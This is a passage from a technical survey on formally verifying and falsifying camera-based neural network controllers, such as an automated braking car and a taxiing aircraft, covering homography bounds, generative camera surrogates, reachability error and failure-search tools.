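The networks do best on roll and sideways movement. Under the paper's assumptions, these only rotate or skew the picture, and training sets often include such changes. Pitch and yaw add perspective distortion, which was rare in the networks' training data. The figures in degrees and metres are approximate because Durand and colleagues had to estimate a focal length for each dataset. Not every failure to certify is a proven weakness, since 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time.

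The results for a runway classifier are more practical. The classifier detects whether the runway is visible, which helps a pilot decide whether to continue the approach. Only 16% of the test images had a certified answer when the camera could move by 10 cm, and only 1% when it could turn by 1°. An aircraft flying at 25 m/s covers 10 cm in four milliseconds. The network wasn't trained for robustness, and Durand and colleagues suggest that future networks should be.

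When the camera changes position, a homography proof requires the scene to be flat, with nothing between the camera and the surface. Road markings and signs usually meet these conditions, but a runway picture that includes trees and hangars meets them only roughly. When the camera only rotates, the homography is correct for any scene.

The method also has to assume what lies beyond the edges of the photograph, because a turning camera sees things the photograph doesn't contain. For CIFAR-10 and turns of up to 2.5°, the verifier certified 34% of images when it filled the missing areas with black and 42% when it filled them with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Like the local robustness proofs discussed earlier, each proof covers only variations of one photograph, but these variations come from realistic camera movement instead of arbitrary pixel noise.

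### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the engineer already has and what varies in S.

| | Interval images for meshes | AbstractSplat and its successor | Homography bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Triangle mesh | Splat scene or neural radiance field | One photograph and the camera's geometry |
| Camera movement | Position only | Position and direction | Position and direction |
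| Other changes | None | Colour, position and opacity of objects | None |
| Objects that hide one another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Furthest published use | Closed loop over 10.5 m | Network outputs | Network outputs |

A mesh is the best choice for a proof about a vehicle that keeps a fixed heading, and is the only one of the three with published closed-loop results. Splats suit real places, turning cameras and scenes with movable objects, as long as only a few parameters vary and the engineer can handle thousands of parts. Homography bounds are the easiest to set up because they work on existing test photographs. They are a good early check, since a network that fails under a 1° turn is unlikely to pass a more demanding proof.

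The braking car doesn't fit any of the three directly, because CARLA's pictures include lighting and textures that the mesh method leaves out. One option is to train a splat scene on CARLA's pictures, as Li and colleagues did with an airport from the simulator Gazebo. The proof would then cover the splat scene instead of CARLA itself. With fixed weather, the verifier would only need to split the distance into parts, since speed doesn't affect the picture. At one second per 4 mm part, as in the airplane test, the benchmark's 60 m would take about four hours. The parts would have to be smaller close to the obstacle, because the picture changes faster there. Splitting the car's sideways position into 100 steps as well would raise the total from four hours to more than two weeks.

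## Replace the renderer with a trained image model and prove safety over time

Instead of bounding a full renderer, several groups train a small neural network to imitate the camera and use that network in the proof. This camera surrogate takes the state and a few extra inputs, the latents z, and produces a picture:

x = ĝ(s, z).

For the braking car, the distance is the only part of s that ĝ uses, and z accounts for differences between pictures taken at the same distance. The runway renderer in NNLander-VeriF is also a network, but its weights follow from the camera's geometry, whereas ĝ's are learned from example pictures.

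Because ĝ uses the same kinds of operations as p and c, a verifier can treat all three as one network, u = c(p(ĝ(s, z))). In the braking benchmark, the combined network has six inputs (distance, speed and four latents), compared with 1,025 for the perception network and controller alone. As with the renderer in CAMUS, the proof covers only the images that ĝ can produce.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) listed realistic camera models and the build-up of error over many time steps as open problems. A surrogate helps with the camera model but makes the build-up worse, because the joined network is larger and its bounds are looser.

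### How error builds up

Suppose an aircraft is y metres to one side of a runway's centreline, and once a second it steers to remove half of that offset. The correction is u = y/2 and the next offset is y′ = y − u. A simple verifier computes the range of u from the range of y, then subtracts the range of u from the range of y.

| Step | True range of y | Computed range of y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 m | 2 to 4 m |
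| 1 | 1 to 2 m | 0 to 3 m |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 m | −1.5 to 3 m |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 m | −3 to 3.75 m |

The true range halves at every step, while the computed range grows by half. As in the x − x example in the first section, the subtraction treats the two ranges as independent, so it combines the largest offset with the smallest correction. If the runway's edges are 10 m from the centreline, the computed range crosses one of them at step 6, when the real aircraft is within 7 cm of the centreline.

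Substituting u = y/2 before computing the range gives y′ = y/2, which is exact. A real network only allows bounds such as "u is within 0.1 m of y/2". Each step then adds at most 0.1 m of error and halves the error from earlier steps, so the total error never exceeds 0.2 m.

Splitting the starting range also tightens the bound. Treating 2 to 3 m and 3 to 4 m separately gives 0.5 to 2.5 m after one step instead of 0 to 3 m. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) recommends splitting to reduce the "wrapping effect", in which interval errors compound in a closed loop.

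With a larger network, the growth can be sudden. In an example from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), the error margin on the controller's output grows from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. Another remedy is to represent two or more steps at once, so that the verifier keeps track of how the later state depends on the earlier one. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls this symbolic reachability, and uses the term concrete reachability for starting again from a plain set at each step. Symbolic reachability is more accurate, but each added step makes the verification problem larger.

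### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a small aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and steers by a camera on its wing. Its state consists of the offset y from the centreline and the heading error θ. A perception network estimates both from a picture, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. (VerifAI, a tool that searches for failures instead of proving their absence, has a taxiing case study too.)

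Katz and colleagues recorded 10,000 pictures in the flight simulator X-Plane along a 200 m stretch of one runway and shrank each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They used these pictures to train a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator produces a picture from a state and some random numbers, and its discriminator learns to distinguish generated pictures from recorded ones. Training them against each other improves both, and only the generator is needed afterwards.

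The latents are two random numbers drawn between −1 and 1. The state doesn't record how far along the runway the aircraft is, so the latents have to account for details such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. However, training doesn't assign a meaning to either latent.

Most verifiers of the time could not process this type of generator, so Katz and colleagues needed a smaller one made only of weighted sums and ReLUs. They first trained a small generator against the existing discriminator, but it produced only pictures of the stretches between the dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered any picture with a dash in view. They got better results by training a small network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy the large generator's pictures, and they used this network in the proof.

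They also limited the latents to values between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the range. This leaves 64% of the original square of latent values. The choice was reasonable, but they based it on image quality rather than on what can happen on a runway.

For the proof, they divided the states into 128 by 128 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle for each cell over all permitted latents. They used these angles to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centreline and stops changing after 16 seconds, so the guarantee also covers all later times. They couldn't prove safety for some starts near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has too little room to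 turn.

Katz and colleagues used recall to measure how well the generator covers the recorded pictures. For each training picture, a verifier finds the closest picture the generator can produce for the same state. Recall is the share of training pictures for which that distance is below a chosen limit. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel changed from white to black, or that all 128 pixels are off by about 0.09. Recall suits a safety proof because missing pictures matter more there than unrealistic extra ones. But the copy scored well on the same pictures the GAN had learned from, so the result doesn't show how well it covers another runway, or the same one in rain.

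### Joining the steps together

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identified two sources of looseness in this method. One-step error comes from bounding the steering angle and the state separately, as in the offset example. Multi-step error comes from expanding the reachable set to whole grid cells after every step.

To reduce the one-step error, they analyze the dynamics F together with the network. They first tried adding F as an extra layer and passing everything to α,β-CROWN. This failed because the aircraft's dynamics contain the tangent of the steering angle, and the tool's initial bounds on that angle extended past 90°, where the tangent is infinite. The version that worked uses nnenum, a verifier that tracks how each output depends on the inputs and represents the reachable states as slanted shapes instead of upright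 boxes.

They unroll the loop to reduce the multi-step error. Chaining two copies of ĝ, p, c and F forms one larger network that maps the current state to the state two steps later, with no rounding to cells in between. Each copy needs its own latents because the picture may vary differently at each step. The single-step analysis is still necessary because an aircraft could leave the runway after one step and be back on it after two.

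| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Katz and colleagues) | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Dynamics included | 40 | 383 | 51 h |
| Dynamics included, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 3,955 h |

The baseline's final set is 175% larger than the two-step method's. This makes little difference on the original problem, because all three sets stay near the centreline. But when Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. Using two steps instead of one made the final set 37% smaller and took 77 times as long.

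### The braking car on a grid

Cai and colleagues also introduced the braking benchmark, which has 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Its GAN has four latents and produces pictures with eight times as many pixels as the runway pictures. Working one step at a time, the verifier proved no cell safe, not even those where the car is 60 m away and barely moving.

Such a car stops within three steps even without braking, but the rounding hides this. The car has to lose 0.3 m/s for its speed to leave its cell completely, which takes a deceleration of 6 m/s² over a single step of 0.05 seconds. With gentler braking, the new range of speeds still overlaps the old cell, so the verifier keeps the whole cell and the car never seems to slow down. Meanwhile, a movement of 1 cm towards the obstacle adds a whole new cell of 60 cm. After enough steps, the computed positions of an almost stationary car reach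 an obstacle 60 m away.

Unrolling three steps reduces the required deceleration to 2 m/s². The car exceeds this without touching the brakes, since its drag alone slows it at 2.53 m/s². Cai and colleagues got a similar effect by running the controller less often, which makes each step longer. Their results depend almost entirely on how much time passes between roundings:

| Time between roundings | Control rate and steps unrolled | Cells proved safe |
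|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 per second, 1 step | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 per second, 2 steps | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 per second, 1 step | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 per second, 3 steps | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 5 per second, 1 step | 2,859 |
| 0.20 s | 10 per second, 2 steps | 2,892 |
| 0.30 s | 10 per second, 3 steps | 5,739 |
| 0.60 s | 5 per second, 3 steps | 6,035 |

A slower controller is easier to verify but slightly less safe. Simulations found failures in 3,463 cells at 20 commands per second and in 3,617 cells at five commands per second. A proof for the slower controller doesn't apply to the faster one. At the original rate, 38.7% of the cells remained undecided, and unrolling more than three steps made the joined network too large to analyse in a reasonable time.

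### A surrogate without latents

In the braking and taxiing proofs, every cell has to be safe for every permitted value of the GAN's noise inputs, or latents. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unnecessary, because latents are there to vary the images, whereas a proof needs the image that belongs to a given state. The paper's surrogate has no latents and produces exactly one image for each state.

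The image model's training loss has two terms. The first penalises differences between the generated and the real picture, with extra weight on dark pixels because the objects that matter in these scenes are darker than the background. The second penalises differences between the controller's commands for the two pictures, because the controller can give different commands for pictures that look almost identical to a person.

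The 2026 revision of the paper tests the surrogate on four tasks, each lasting 20 steps. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole within 12° of upright. In MountainCar, a weak car must reach the top of a hill. A pendulum must swing to near upright, and a braking car must stop within 3.5 m of an obstacle without hitting it.

Geng and colleagues score each run by its robustness, the margin by which it meets the requirement (negative if it fails). For a set of starting states, a verifier computes lower and upper limits on this margin, and it can reach a verdict if both have the same sign. The table compares the width of the interval between these limits with and without latents. It also shows how far the runs drift from those with the real camera, as a percentage of the range of states.

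| Task | Interval width, noise latents | Interval width, no latents | Drift, noise latents | Drift, no latents, trained on pictures only | Drift, no latents, trained on pictures and commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.963 | 0.014 | 5.49% | 0.46% | 0.80% |
| MountainCar | 0.322 | 0.173 | 3.52% | 3.05% | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Braking | 1.832 | 0.477 | 5.26% | 5.28% | 4.45% |

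Without latents, the intervals are 1.9 to 69 times narrower. Training on commands makes a large difference for MountainCar and little difference for the others. In the revision, the average squared pixel error without latents is 3 to 17 times lower than the GAN's, although the University of Florida lab's announcement, *New preprint*, had described the pictures as slightly less perfect than those made with random latents.

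Raising the weight on the commands to 1,000 times the chosen value increased the pictures' error to between 3 and 11 times that of training on pictures alone, and hardly improved the commands. As Geng and colleagues observe, a surrogate trained this way imitates the camera only as far as one particular controller needs. An engineer who retrains the controller may have to retrain the surrogate as well.

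The comparison also favours a surrogate without latents because each state in these tasks has exactly one picture, so latents have no real variation to represent and only widen the bounds. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate may struggle with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

### Which range to split

Bounding the images and the perception network causes 36% to 62% of the looseness, depending on the task, when starting boxes span 1% of the permitted range in each dimension, and 83% to 96% when they span 10%. Splitting undecided boxes helps, but CartPole has four state variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn), so halving all four ranges turns one box into 16.

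Geng and colleagues split one variable's range at a time, using simulation to choose which. For each variable, they cut the box in half along that variable, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and add up the differences between the two runs' commands. They then split the variable with the largest total. This action-guided splitting finds variables that matter only indirectly. For example, a single picture doesn't show the cart's speed, but the speed determines where the cart appears in later pictures.

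| Rule for splitting four-variable CartPole | Undecided after 800 s |
|---|---|
| Variable that changes the current command most | 86.11% |
| Variable that changes the safety margin most | 63.36% |
| All four variables | 21.88% |
| Widest range | 17.94% |
| Action-guided | 8.18% |

The two worst rules rarely split the cart's speed, because speed has no effect on the current picture and little effect on the safety margin. All five rules use a statistical model, fitted to 1,000 simulated runs, to decide which boxes to examine first. A poor model slows the verification but can't produce a false proof, because every verdict comes from the computed reachable set.

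Splitting can't make up for very loose bounds. With plain intervals, the verifier examined more than 130,000 boxes in the 800 seconds but proved none safe. With linear bounds, it examined about a tenth as many and decided most of the set. The method also has trouble with a harder version of the braking task, in which brake strength and drag are also uncertain. Even with action-guided splitting, 55.55% of that set remained undecided, although it covers only distances from 6 to 8 m and speeds from 6 to 6.4 m/s.

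### Latents that stand for physical conditions

In *Stochastic World Models*, Akinwande and colleagues keep the latents but make each one a physical quantity that the simulator records with every training picture. Their colour version of the braking benchmark has one latent, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0° to 90°. They recorded 240 approaches in CARLA, each with a different sun height, and trained the surrogate to reproduce each picture from its distance, speed and sun height. Training took about 30 seconds.

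The state determines the layout of the picture. The latent enters only near the end, rescaling and shifting the brightness of whole layers, so it can darken the road but can't move the obstacle. The rescaling multiplies a quantity that depends on the sun by one that depends on the state. Such products don't occur in ReLU networks, but verifiers can bound them with linear functions. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, for example, their product is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of the two.

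The surrogates are much smaller than the GANs. The table compares them on pictures outside the new surrogates' training data. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a structural similarity of 1 means the two pictures are identical.

| Pictures | Surrogate | Weights | Typical pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Runway | World model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
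| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The advantage is modest in the runway comparison, which is the fairest because Akinwande and colleagues trained both networks on the same pictures. Cai and colleagues had already trained the braking GANs and did not publish their training pictures. If those pictures showed a different stretch of road or were cropped differently, that alone would make the GANs score badly.

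### Deciding all 10,000 cells

Akinwande and colleagues classified every cell in the braking benchmark, 6,536 as safe and 3,464 as unsafe, using the older grey GAN rather than the new surrogate. This took 1,043 GPU-hours. They first simulate thousands of runs from each cell to find failures. From each remaining cell, they carry a separate box of states forward without rounding it to the grid. They split each cell that stays undecided into up to 36 smaller ones, or 144 for three of the cells. For some, they also work backwards from the crash and show that the forward set can't reach it in the time left.

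The images don't affect the safety result in most of these cells. A car that never brakes still slows at 2.53 m/s², so from speed v it stops within about v²/5.06 metres. It also stops within the benchmark's 11.9 seconds, because coasting to a halt from the top speed of 30 m/s takes 11.86. By this formula, 3,776 cells are safe whatever the images show. About 3,300 others contain starts so close and fast that even full braking comes too late. The perception network affects the result only in the remaining cells, roughly 2,900 of them.

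An intermediate attempt, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), supports this calculation. It applied CLIPPER, a tool that can split the reachable set during a run as well as at the start, to the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. On 12 standard control problems without cameras, CLIPPER produced results for 10, more than any competing tool. On the braking car it settled 1,116 cells, but 1,105 of those needed only the stopping-distance formula. Adding those 1,105 to the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved safe gives 3,774, almost exactly the number of cells that are safe without braking, so the earlier proofs had established practically nothing about the perception network.

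| Verification | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Safe cells that depend on the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey GAN | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | almost none |
| CLIPPER, grey GAN | 3,785 | 3,463 | 2,752 | about 10 |
| *Stochastic World Models*, grey GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | about 2,760 |
| *Stochastic World Models*, colour world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | at least 900 |

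The totals include cells that arithmetic alone decides, so the improvement from about 10 cells to 2,760 is much larger than they suggest. The colour result is also weaker than it looks, because the run decides over 80% of the grid in 550 GPU-hours but arithmetic alone decides about 71%. The verifier had not yet analysed nearly all of the undecided cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

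Analysing several steps at once was very useful to Cai and colleagues, but it decided only three cells of the grey benchmark and none of the colour one for Akinwande and colleagues, who don't know why. It may have helped Cai and colleagues mainly by avoiding rounding to grid cells, which Akinwande and colleagues' forward analysis already avoids.

### The cost of attention layers

The perception network in the original colour benchmark contains an attention layer, which compares every part of the picture with every other part and gives more weight to the parts that matter. The layer multiplies and divides many quantities that all depend on the picture, and verifiers can bound the results only loosely. Akinwande and colleagues therefore obtained the colour result with a simpler convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. They compared three perception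 networks by giving each about 10 GPU-hours on the same block of cells.

| Perception network | Weights | Average error in distance | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

The most accurate network takes about an hour per cell to verify, and the convolutional one takes five minutes, so a developer who wants a proof has a reason to choose the less accurate network. The surrogate's size also matters. The colour GAN has attention layers of its own, and verifying a system with it requires more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on the graphics processor that Akinwande and colleagues used.

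### The dispute over latents

The three kinds of surrogate support different claims, even when the verifier returns the same "proved".

| Latents | What a proof about the braking car could claim |
|---|---|
| Random noise | The car stops for every picture the generator draws with noise between −0.01 and 0.01. |
| None | The car stops if the camera shows exactly the one picture the surrogate draws at each distance. |
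| Physical quantities | The car stops for every sun height from 0° to 90°, as the surrogate draws it. |

The claim about noise is hard to interpret because nobody can tell whether a noise value of 0.01 corresponds to a passing cloud or to nothing in particular, so there is no principled way to choose the limits. The limits in the braking benchmark are also extremely narrow. Cai and colleagues list the generator's four noise inputs as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so only about four in a billion random draws have all four values within 0.01 of zero. The complete result for the grey benchmark therefore covers almost no variation in the pictures and is close to a proof without latents. Wider limits would cover more pictures but loosen the bounds, and splitting the states wouldn't help, because every small box of states would still be combined with the full range of noise.

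Geng and colleagues conclude that latents should be removed. Akinwande and colleagues object that a surrogate without them leaves out the variation in lighting and weather that makes cameras difficult. If half of the training pictures show a road at noon and half show it at dusk, a surrogate that minimises squared error and has no input to distinguish them learns the average, a dim road that appears in neither set. A proof would then cover that average picture but neither of the real conditions. If the simulator's conditions are fixed, however, each state has only one picture, and latents only make the verification looser.

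Physical latents give the clearest claim, and they fit the scene descriptions discussed earlier. If a description limits the sun to between 30° and 35°, the verifier can use those numbers directly. However, the guarantee covers only the quantities that the developers varied. The colour benchmark varies only the sun's height, so the proof doesn't cover rain, fog or a different obstacle. The surrogate also has to draw the sun's effect correctly, which Akinwande and colleagues have tested only on simulated pictures.

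Their proof also lets the latent take a new value at every step, so the sun may jump from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second. This is sound because a steady sun is one of the cases covered. But it makes the proof harder than necessary, and some of the failures could involve a jumping sun that no real car would meet. In their harder braking task, Geng and colleagues treat the unknown strength of the brakes as an extra state variable that never changes during a run. Treating the sun's height the same way would keep it constant, but would add a third range to split.

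## Search for failures using the simulator's structure

Proof attempts often end without a verdict, as on the colour braking benchmark and in CamVerif's runs with distant targets. Sometimes a proof isn't worth starting, because the renderer or the perception network is too large, or the requirement covers minutes of driving rather than seconds. In either case, an engineer can search for failures instead. A search runs the simulator's own renderer and the actual network, without a surrogate or an over-approximation, so anyone can replay the failures it finds.

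### A score for how close a run came to failing

Falsification means searching for a scene s whose simulated run breaks the requirement. A plain pass or fail gives little guidance on where to look next. Most tools therefore compute the robustness score that Geng and colleagues used, written ρ here: the margin by which a run meets the requirement, negative if it fails. (This has nothing to do with the local robustness of a network.) Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules:

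| Requirement | Robustness ρ |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 at one moment | The value of h |
| Not A | Minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| Always A, within a time window | The smallest value in the window |
| Eventually A, within a time window | The largest value in the window |

Falsification becomes a problem of minimising the score ρ, and the search can stop as soon as ρ falls below zero. A score of zero is inconclusive (*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, 2026).

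Suppose the braking car starts 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It coasts, slowing at 2.53 m/s², until the network first recognises the obstacle at a distance of r metres. Then it brakes fully, at 7.93 m/s². The requirement is that the distance always stays above zero, so ρ is the smallest distance during the run. The squared speed at r is 400 − 5.06(60 − r), and dividing it by 15.86 gives the stopping distance. Therefore

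ρ = r − (96.4 + 5.06r)/15.86 ≈ 0.681r − 6.08.

A negative result shows how far past the front of the obstacle the car would have stopped. Suppose also that the network recognises the obstacle later when the sun is low:

| Sun's height | Recognition distance r | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 30 m | 14.4 m |
| 30° | 20 m | 7.5 m |
| 10° | 10 m | 0.7 m |
| 5° | 8 m | −0.6 m |

The first three runs all pass, but their scores fall steadily, so the search tries a lower sun and finds the crash.

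The score can lose this information when a requirement combines different units. If the car must also stay below 20.5 m/s, the speed margin is 0.5 in every run, because the car starts at 20 m/s. The score is the smaller of the two margins, so it is 0.5 for each of the first three scenes and the trend disappears. One remedy is to divide each quantity by a typical size, as in Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. With typical sizes of 10 m and 1 m/s, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.07, so the third scene stands out again.

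### Searching scenes instead of pixels

VerifAI is a toolkit that searches over scene parameters. It takes a Scenic program or a list of ranges, picks a scene, runs the simulator and records ρ in a table. Some of its search algorithms use earlier scores to choose the next scene.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Like the system that Katz and colleagues later verified with a camera surrogate, TaxiNet has a wing camera, a network that estimates offset and heading, and a handwritten controller. Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they didn't know in advance where the gaps in the training data were.

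The search space had six parameters: two for the starting position and one each for the heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course. It had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. By the rules above, ρ is 1.5 m minus the largest offset after the tenth second.

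In about 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. Plotting ρ against each parameter revealed three patterns:

- TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- Around 1,350 to 1,500 m along the runway, ρ fell to about −30, which means the aircraft ended up more than 30 m off the centreline. Another runway crosses there and hides the markings.
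- On clear afternoons performance was erratic, although the pictures were bright.

The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. When they reran the clear-sky scenes in the X-Plane flight simulator without shadows, the erratic behaviour disappeared. Only a simulator lets an engineer remove one step of image formation and leave everything else unchanged. To find out which component was at fault, the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true offset and heading from the simulator. Every failed run then met the requirement, so the network was responsible for all the failures.

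Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the training set the same size.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the search program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes from the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

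The evenly spread scenes come from a Halton sequence, which fills the gaps between earlier samples. In one dimension it begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8. The last network did better at the crossing than the other retrained ones but worse on the rest of the runway. Concentrating on known failures can also make a network worse. Adding 20% more images to the second network's training set and training it further raised its success rate from 82% to 85% when the new images showed ordinary scenes, but lowered it to 73% when they showed only the crossing.

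The study is better evidence for describing scenes by meaningful parameters than for guided search. Almost half of the original runs failed, so random sampling found many failures. Guided search came after the first retraining and used the cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts its sampling towards low scores. After about 1,200 runs, the search had located the crossing by itself, putting 79% of its starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m.

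### Separating the network from the rest of the system

Many of a network's errors have no effect on safety. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, look only for the errors that do. Their example is an emergency brake on a car that approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 m away, at up to 40 mph. A radar measures distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier. The method has four steps:

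1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one, and use simulation to find the starting speeds and distances that don't lead to a crash.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starts that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the wrong one. They form the region of uncertainty.
4. Find pictures in that region that the real classifier gets wrong, and simulate the full system with them.

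The first three steps vary only two numbers and need no pictures. For the fourth, Dreossi and colleagues described each picture by three scene parameters: the other vehicle's position across the road, its distance and the brightness. They tested AlexNet, a widely used image classifier, on 1,000 evenly spread combinations and found that it often missed vehicles in the middle of the road. They then ran the whole system:

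| Starting speed and distance | Vehicle detected? | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mph, 45 m | No (middle of the road) | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Yes (to the right) | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | No (middle of the road) | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Yes (to the left) | 12.41 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | No | 9.93 |

In the last row, the classifier misses the vehicle but the car still stops in time. A second classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated error at a distance of 4.88 m, which had no effect because the radar covers that range.

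The third step assumes that a classifier that is always wrong is the most dangerous one, which isn't true of every controller. If a car brakes for some frames and releases the brake for others, occasional errors could cause a crash from a starting state where constant errors wouldn't, and the search would have discarded that state. Sampling also leaves some pictures untested. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division could support a proof, given a verifier for the two simplified systems and a way to cover the whole region of uncertainty.

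### Derivatives through the simulator

In the braking example, the derivative of ρ with respect to r is 0.681, so recognising the obstacle one metre later reduces the margin by 68 cm. Without a formula, a tool can estimate such derivatives by changing one parameter at a time, which takes an extra run per parameter. Automatic differentiation instead applies the chain rule to every operation in the simulator and obtains all the derivatives in one backward pass.

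*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) reports that this typically makes a run two to three times slower. One of its problems, a drone swarm in uncertain wind, has 1,280 wind parameters, so changing them one at a time would take 1,280 extra runs.

Following the derivative downhill leads to one nearby failure and may miss others. Dawson and Fan therefore draw a varied set of failures, choosing each scene with probability

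p(s) ∝ p₀(s) · exp(J(s)).

Here p₀(s) is the likelihood of the scene, and J(s) is a cost that is high when the system performs badly. A scene half as likely as another comes up equally often if its cost is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The sampler moves each scene in a direction that increases this probability, adds random noise, and then accepts or rejects the move. The method alternates between finding failures and improving the design. A version without derivatives leaves out the directed part of the move, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the derivatives.

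With derivatives, the method found solutions with up to 10 times lower J (the measure of bad performance) and needed as few as half the iterations. Each iteration takes two to three times as long, so derivatives improve the solution but don't save time.

Dawson and Fan also tested two simpler methods. One improves the design against a fixed set of random scenes, and the other uses plain gradient descent to find and repair failures. For the drone swarm and a power grid, both methods appeared to repair every predicted failure, but tests on 100,000 random scenes still produced many bad outcomes.

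None of these problems involves a camera. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) added a camera in *RADIUM*, so they also needed derivatives of the renderer g. CARLA doesn't provide these, and they wrote their own simulator and a simple ray tracer instead. Their tasks include overtaking on a highway, crossing an intersection, flying a drone among obstacles and grasping objects, with 4 to 30 scene parameters each. Computing derivatives made runs 1.1 to 4.7 times slower.

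Methods that used derivatives clearly did better on the tasks without a camera. With a camera, plain gradient descent was no better than L2C, a black-box method based on reinforcement learning. Dawson and colleagues suspect that objects hiding one another made the renderer's derivatives unreliable. Both versions of RADIUM achieved low failure rates, and the one with derivatives was better on some tasks, partly because its sampler can reject a large step caused by a bad derivative.

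For the highway task, repair cut the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% in 1,000 simulated scenes. On a one-tenth-scale car, failures fell from 5 in 20 trials to 1 in 20. If the repair had made no difference, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

### Is vehicle motion enough?

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) searches for failures without the renderer's derivatives. It changes the steering and acceleration of the other cars until one of them collides with the tested car. These changes move the other cars through the dynamics F, and they also alter what the tested car observes and therefore its response, c(p(g(s))). KING uses the derivatives of the motion and ignores those of the response, although the tested car still reacts in every simulation.

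The comparison used each of 80 routes with one, two and four other cars, for a total of 240 scenarios of 20 seconds each. Every method had 180 seconds of computing time per route. A collision counted only if the other cars stayed on the road and didn't hit one another.

| Search method | Seconds per iteration | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1.38 | 66.7% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 1.73 | 65.0% |
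| CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | 1.40 | 68.3% |
| All derivatives | 3.27 | 75.8% |
| Motion derivatives only (KING) | 1.90 | 82.5% |

The best black-box method found four more collisions than random search, while KING found 38 more. KING also beat the version that uses all derivatives, but that version completed only about 55 iterations in the time available, compared with KING's 95. The result shows that the shortcut makes better use of limited time, but the renderer's derivatives may still be useful.

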